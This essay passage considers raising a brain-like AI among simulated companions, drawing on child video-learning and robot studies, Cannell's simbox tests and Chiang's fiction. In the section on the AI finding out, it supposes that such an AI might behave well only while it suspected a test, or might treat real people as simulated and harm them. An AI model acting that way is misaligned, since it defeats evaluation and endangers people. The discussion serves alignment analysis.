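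Later work makes this less certain. In *Let's Chat* (2018), 176 toddlers had to use a speaker's gaze to work out which of two objects, hidden or visible, she meant by "modi". They learned the word from a responsive person in the room but not from one on a screen. The older ones, at 30 months, even learned from a person in the room who followed a script and ignored what they did. But these children had never used video chat. In earlier studies, toddlers who first spent five minutes playing and talking with a woman on a live screen then followed her directions about as well as if she had been in the room. They may have needed that time to discover that she, unlike people on television, could respond to them.

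*Learning from video* (Strouse and Samson, 2021) combined 59 reports on children up to age six. On average, children learned about half a standard deviation less from video than face to face. Live video was no better than recordings, which suggests that the lack of responsiveness doesn't explain the whole gap. The gap shrank with age, and it may be smaller than it looks if researchers were more likely to publish studies that found one.

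### From speech sounds to values

These experiments don't settle whether an AI could learn values from recordings. Some of the difficulty may be specific to babies and flat screens. A simulated world could show a recorded person at full size in the AI's room, and engineers could make the AI want to pay attention to her. But if they copied human social drives closely, they might also copy whatever makes a baby learn speech from someone in the room and ignore the television.

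The need for a live person also depends on what infants are learning. *Plasticity after perceptual narrowing for voice perception* cites a study in which babies of eight to ten months regained the ability to tell apart faces of another race after three weeks of daily videos, and another in which one-year-olds learned foreign rhythms from a CD.

In 1963, Albert Bandura, Dorothea Ross and Sheila Ross reported that nursery-school children who had watched a film of an adult attacking an inflatable doll were about as aggressive afterwards as children who had seen the attack live. Children evidently copy behaviour from film, but the test took place soon after the viewing and showed how they would treat a doll, not what they cared about.

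In another respect, values should be harder to learn from recordings than speech is. The babies didn't learn to tell the speech sounds apart even though the DVD contained every sound they needed. A recording meant to teach values would also lack some of the necessary material, because it can't approve of something a particular baby has just done or comfort her when she cries.

The content of a recording probably matters too. In *Third Party Social Interaction and Word Learning from Video*, 64 toddlers saw a speaker name an object. Both live and on video, they were more likely to learn the word when she was talking to another adult than when she spoke to them directly. This fits Byrnes's emphasis on watching, and it suggests showing the AI people interacting with one another rather than presenters addressing the camera.

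Children also learn more from a screen when they have company. According to the University of South Dakota, 88 toddlers in an experiment learned words best when a parent joined in the viewing, even if the person on the screen could respond. Lytle, Garcia-Sierra and Kuhl let nine-month-olds start foreign-language clips by touching a screen, and brain measurements showed that those paired with another baby learned more. An AI could watch its recordings with a peer, or with a simulated grandmother who paused them to ask, for example, why a man had lied to his brother.

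## What is lost when every partner is artificial

Perhaps nothing is lost. The strongest case for raising an AI entirely among artificial companions runs as follows:

1. What a learner comes to value depends only on its design, including its innate drives, and on what reaches its senses.
2. A perfect simulation of human company would send to its senses whatever human company would have sent.
3. So an AI that grew up in a perfect simulation would have the same values as one that grew up with people.

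The first premise is almost trivially true of a computer program, because its state at any moment follows from its starting state, its inputs and any random numbers it has drawn. A mother can affect the AI only through what it sees, hears and feels of her.

Because the AI's input depends on what it does, the second premise requires the simulation to respond correctly to anything the AI might try, including things no child has ever done. For those, it is unclear what a correct response would be, since nobody has raised a brain-like AI among people to compare with.

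A very good simulation is also not the same as a perfect one. Let ε be the chance that a simulated companion's next word differs from the one a real companion would have said. Over *n* words, the chance that the two lives differ at all is at most

*1 − (1 − ε)ⁿ*

Twenty years of conversation amounts to 87 million tokens. Over that many tokens, the chance is at most 8% if ε is one in a billion. If ε is one in a million, the upper limit is practically 100%, so there is no longer any guarantee.

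This weakens the argument less than it might seem. Two decent human families would also give a child different lives, and the child would probably turn out all right in either. Small random differences may not matter much, but consistent ones are more worrying, such as the tendency of many simulated people to agree too easily. The argument therefore supports the more modest conclusion that a good simulation should produce roughly the right values if its errors do not all lean in one direction.

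Even the original conclusion would not show that nothing is lost, because it covers only the AI's values at the end of its upbringing. An AI that keeps learning after that will find out about its own past, including whether its mother is a living person or was a program.

The argument also leaves out everyone except the learner. Adults who bring up a child get to know her, so they notice when something is wrong and take her side. An AI raised by a simulated family would arrive among people who had never met it.

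The AI might also mind that all its partners were artificial, even if it had turned out well. In 1974 the philosopher Robert Nozick asked whether people would plug themselves into a machine that could give them any experience they liked. He thought they had good reason to refuse, because they want to make friends and write novels, and the machine would only make them feel as if they had. An AI with human-like wants might likewise want its childhood friendships to have been real.

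### What a perfect simulation could not supply

Many possible losses come from faults in the simulation, such as companions who forget promises or never object to anything. Better simulators would reduce these losses. The losses in the table have more to do with what the companions are and who controls them.

| What a human partner can offer | Would a perfect simulation supply it? |
|---|---|
| Independence from the designers | Only if the designers leave it alone |
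| Something real at stake | Only by creating someone who can be hurt |
| A need for the learner's help | Yes, as far as the learner can tell |
| Honesty about being a person | No |

Suppose the AI has an aunt who thinks it should sometimes disobey its makers. She could be played by a real woman who says what she thinks, or she could be simulated, with the makers reading her conversations every evening and rewriting her persona if they dislike what she said. The AI may hear the same words from either aunt while the makers approve of her. But if the makers are wrong about something, only the real aunt is independent enough to keep contradicting them.

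Simulation itself does not cause this problem. Makers could create it with a human actor by giving her a script and firing her for departing from it. They could avoid it with the simulated aunt by leaving her alone, or by letting an outside group write her persona and have the final say.

It would be tempting to interfere, though. In Ted Chiang's science-fiction novella *The Lifecycle of Software Objects* (2010), a company breeds childlike digital creatures called digients. A few days before they go on sale, one of them bumps into a toy bridge and swears, using a word it learned from a trainer. The company restores all the digients from copies three days old, which erases their first experience of rolling down a hill. The novella is useful as a thought experiment about how people might treat digital minds, but because it is fiction, it is not evidence of how those minds would behave.

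Real stakes are harder to supply. Suppose the AI promises to sit with a sick friend and goes swimming instead. A human friend would spend the afternoon alone. But if the program generates characters only when the AI is looking, nothing happens to a simulated friend that afternoon, and the program makes him look sad the next morning. The AI sees the same sad face in both cases and could learn the same lesson.

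Simulated stakes may teach an AI as well as real ones do. They also let it make its worst mistakes without hurting anyone, as flight simulators do for pilots. To make the friend's loneliness real, the designers would have to create someone who can feel lonely and then leave him alone for the afternoon.

Whether an AI and its simulated partners depend on each other is mostly a matter of good design. Flanagan, Zhang and colleagues point out in *Can You Help Me* (2026) that helping is a consistent part of how children form connections with people, animals and even toys. Suppose the AI's simulated father has a fever and needs water. If the AI doesn't bring any, a cautious designer might have a neighbour bring it so that the story can continue. A better simulation would let the father get worse, because the neighbour's help would teach the AI that somebody else always steps in.

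Children will exchange favours with an artificial partner too. In *Children's Reciprocity and Relationship Formation With a Robot Across Age*, 147 children aged 5 to 12 played an ultimatum game with a robot and with another child. In this game, one player proposes how to divide something, and if the other refuses, neither gets anything. The children reciprocated with the robot much as they did with the other child.

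A woman who raises a child gives up sleep, money and time she could have spent on something else. A simulated mother can look tired, but if she has no experiences, she gives up nothing. The AI wouldn't notice the difference while it was growing up, but it might feel less grateful when it found out.

A simulated caregiver cannot be both honest and perfectly realistic. Suppose the AI asks its simulated mother whether she is a person. A perfect simulation of a human mother would say yes, which is false, and making her more realistic would only make the lie harder to detect. If she tells the truth, she is no longer a perfect simulation.

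### When the AI finds out

Cannell's plan depends on lying to the agents about their situation, or at least on not telling them. *LOVE in a simbox is all you need* gives two reasons for this. An AI that understood its situation might be hard to contain. It would also spoil the test, because an agent that sees its life as a test with a reward at the end has a selfish reason to behave well, so the judges can't tell whether it is altruistic.

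For the same reason, Cannell wants to keep religions with divine judgement out of the simulated worlds. He admits that people have repeatedly invented such religions, and says that our own world would make a rather poor simbox. His agents would also have no concept of a computer.

The agents in Cannell's tests might never learn the secret, because they generally live and die inside the simulation. But Cannell suggests that after several worlds have ended, the judges could remove the losing agents from the simulation, including the dead ones, and ask which winner's world they would like to return to. Their choices would help to show which winner had treated others best, but the agents would also learn, all at once, that they had lived in a simulation.

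An AI that grew up in a simulation and then came to live with people could not be kept from finding out that its upbringing was simulated. It would remember twenty years of life but be perhaps a week old by the calendar. It would soon learn about computers and language models, and it might well read Cannell's essay.

The AI's trust in its makers would probably suffer first. They had let it believe something false all its life because this suited them, and everyone it loved had taken part. If they then told it that its new world was real, it would have little reason to believe them. It might suspect another test and behave well only while it suspected one. Or it might decide that the people it met were also simulated and that hurting them did not matter.

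The AI's values might survive better than its trust, depending on how it learned them. If it keeps promises because its grandmother did and it wants to be like her, it may lose much of its reason to keep them when it learns that she was a program. But if she explained that a broken promise can leave someone waiting in the rain, that would still be true. Designers who expect the AI to find out thus have another reason to make its companions explain why they act as they do.

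The nearest human parallel is a child who learns late that he was adopted. In *Delaying Adoption Disclosure*, Baden surveyed 254 adult adoptees. Those who had found out at three or older reported more distress and lower life satisfaction, even after she controlled for how long they had known and how they coped. The survey can't show that the delay caused the distress, because families that put off telling a child may differ in other ways.

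A second parallel involves children born through egg donation, sperm donation or surrogacy. *A Longitudinal Study of Families Formed Through Third-Party Assisted Reproduction* (Golombok, Jones and colleagues, 2023) followed such families from the children's infancy to adulthood. At age 20, the children's wellbeing and family relationships were no worse than those of children conceived naturally, according to the University of Cambridge. But the findings suggested that it helped to tell children about their origins before they started school.

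In both cases, learning about an unusual origin late seems to matter more than the origin itself. The AI's position could be worse, because adoptive parents who keep the secret are still real people who may love the child, whereas the AI might discover that no real person had been there. The adoptees in Baden's survey said that supportive relationships and seeking contact with their birth relatives helped. An AI whose mother was a simulator trained on records of real parents' words might similarly ask to meet some of those parents.

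Chiang's novella suggests how hard it might be to keep up a disguise. A digient called Andro is devoted to the man who trained him as a personal assistant. A company wants to use copies of Andro, so it installs a filter that makes each copy's new owner look and sound like the trainer. The filter never works for more than a couple of hours, and the copies keep looking for the real man. A simulated family would have to keep up its disguise for twenty lived years.

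The alternative is to tell the AI from the start. As soon as it could understand, its mother could explain that she was a program, that people had made this place, and that some of them would visit. The AI would then not discover the truth suddenly, and it would have a better reason to believe its makers later. It could also study computers as it grew up, and visitors wouldn't have to pretend to be villagers.

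If the designers were open with the AI about the simulation, they would lose some of their best tests. They could no longer see how it treated weaker companions when it thought nobody would know, because it would know that somebody could be watching at any time. They could run those tests on other AIs that had not been told, but those AIs would have been raised differently from the one the designers cared about. The AI might also care less about companions it knew to be programs.

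If an AI will eventually live with people, the case for telling it that its partners are artificial seems stronger than the case for secrecy. It will find out anyway, and the designers can only decide when. Secrecy makes more sense for AIs that will never leave the simulation, if it is acceptable to create them at all.

### What children learn from robots

Children can see that a robot isn't human, so experiments with robots give some idea of whether an openly artificial companion could still have an influence. In *Can social robots affect children's prosocial behavior?* (2021), 61 children aged 8 to 10 took turns with a robot at a game against a computer, and could give away some stickers after each of four rounds. Children who saw a very generous robot gave away more than those who saw a less generous one.

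The generous robot made children more likely to give something in the first round only, but its effect on how much they gave was clearest in the last round. It also led them to think that giving was more common among other children. They had already met many other children, yet still took a machine as a guide to how people behave. An AI raised in a simulated village would have little besides artificial partners to learn from.

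A robot's responses can matter as well as the example it sets. NTT's *Interaction with Robots Found to Promote Prosocial Behavior in Five-Year-Olds* (2025) describes an experiment with 112 children in four groups of 28. The first group interacted with a robot that talked and gestured. The second faced a robot that only replayed set speech and movements from time to time, the third faced one that didn't move, and the fourth had no robot. Each child then divided ten stickers between themselves and another person, with the robot present if there was one.

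Only the children who had interacted with the robot shared more than children who had no robot. They did not think it was smarter or better at seeing things than the robot that replayed set phrases, but they were more likely to think it felt happy or sad.

Being watched may explain much of this. Children start to care what others think of them at about five, and they share more when someone is watching. In Byrnes's terms, the robot may have triggered a wish for approval without making the children care more about the person who got the stickers.

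A robot's effect on children is not consistent, either. In *The effect of a social robot on the sharing behavior*, Li, Liu and Pang (2025) counted the stickers that young children shared when a person, a robot or nobody was watching. Three-year-olds shared an average of 3.11 in front of a person, 3.59 in front of a robot and 1.59 when nobody was watching. Five-year-olds averaged 3.93, 3.11 and 3.30 in the same conditions, so the robot seems to have made no difference to them. Individual children varied by about two stickers in either direction.

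It is also unclear how far children think of robots as machines. The review *Social robots and children's development* reports that children often treat robots as having minds and moral standing. According to CORDIS's *Future friends*, the CHILDROBOT project found that being open about a robot being a machine can make children trust it less and feel less friendship for it. Honesty may therefore weaken the bond, though nothing suggests that honesty destroys it.

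All these children had grown up among people and already knew how to share. The robots made some of them share more for a few minutes, which is much easier than teaching generosity to someone who has never met a person. We don't yet know whether care learned from artificial partners would extend to real people.

### The welfare of the learner and its companions

Byrnes expects a brain-like AI to be conscious no matter how its designers choose its goals, and even if they try to prevent consciousness. If he is right, both the AI and its peers could suffer, and it would matter how people treated them. Simulated people are a harder case. Nobody knows whether the characters a language model plays feel anything, because the model may be like an actor who can play a grieving widow without having lost anyone.

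This creates a dilemma for the designers. If the AI's companions have no experiences, nobody has ever loved it. If they do, the designers have created people to give the AI a childhood, and would be pausing, editing and eventually deleting them. A village of a hundred would live through a combined 2,000 years in a single 20-year upbringing. Five test runs at S = 1,000 would bring the total to 10,000 years in about five weeks of clock time.

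Byrnes gives arguments for and against making conscious AI, and says he has no good answers. One view is that nobody should create such minds before they know what they are doing. The opposite view is that if AI wipes out humanity, it might be better to leave behind minds that could enjoy the world, preferably ones with something like human social feelings. Byrnes also expects the public to decide for other reasons, and to sympathise with AIs that have charm and cute animated faces.

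Cannell thinks that preventing a catastrophe has to come first for now, but he proposes some concessions that would take few resources. Designers could avoid or fake some of the agents' pain. They could also store every agent that might matter morally and revive it once that was safe. He estimates that storing a human-sized mind cost about $100 a year in 2022. If hardware became as efficient as a brain, running one would take about $10 of electricity a year.

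Reducing an AI's pain might interfere with its upbringing. If sympathy works as Byrnes thinks, an AI that had never been hurt or frightened might not respond to distress in anyone else. Designers would have to cause some distress to find out how little is enough for sympathy to develop.

Cannell's costs also leave out companionship. A revived agent would need somebody to talk to as well as electricity. In Chiang's novella, owners who suspend their digients for a while hardly ever restart them. The archives probably hold millions of saved copies, which stay suspended because nobody wants to look after them.

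Suppose an AI that was still growing up ran at a speedup of S = 1,000. If the hardware running its companions failed for an hour while its own kept going, the AI would spend six weeks alone. Designers could prevent this by making the AI and its companions stop together. It would be harder to notice loneliness in an AI that had companions who meant nothing to it.

Chiang also imagines digital minds running fast without people. The company in his story speeds up newborn digients only while they learn to see and move, which takes a few months for them but about a week of clock time. It then slows them to real time so that people can teach them to talk and get along with others. Later, some researchers copy digients that can already read and put them on islands with books and teaching software. They run the islands at high speed, hoping that a civilisation will develop.

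At first the digients keep to their school timetable out of habit, but then they abandon it, drift into loose groups and forget what they knew. They aren't violent, and some of their former owners are satisfied that they aren't suffering. The researchers try automated rewards and hardships, which keep a few groups from going wild, but no group develops advanced technology.

Another firm in the story breeds digients that need very little social contact. It discards most of them as psychologically damaged. The few it keeps will study happily for weeks with only software to teach them, and some do better at mathematics than digients raised by people. But they are so obsessive and charmless that hardly anyone wants to spend time with them.

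Chiang made all this up, and another writer could have had the islanders build a city. The islanders also had no simulated adults, so their failure isn't evidence of how a language model would do as a parent. But the solitary digients suggest a risk that real developers should consider. Developers who try many designs in cheap artificial worlds and keep the ones that cause the least trouble may end up choosing minds that don't need anyone. These might be the designs whose social drives worked least well.

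Towards the end of the novella, Ana, who has spent years raising a digient, tries to interest a technology company in her work. She realises that the company wants something that responds like a person, without owing it anything. She thinks this is impossible, because the experience that makes a digient capable also makes it deserve respect. If she is right, a simulated mother who remembered raising a child for twenty years might deserve respect too.
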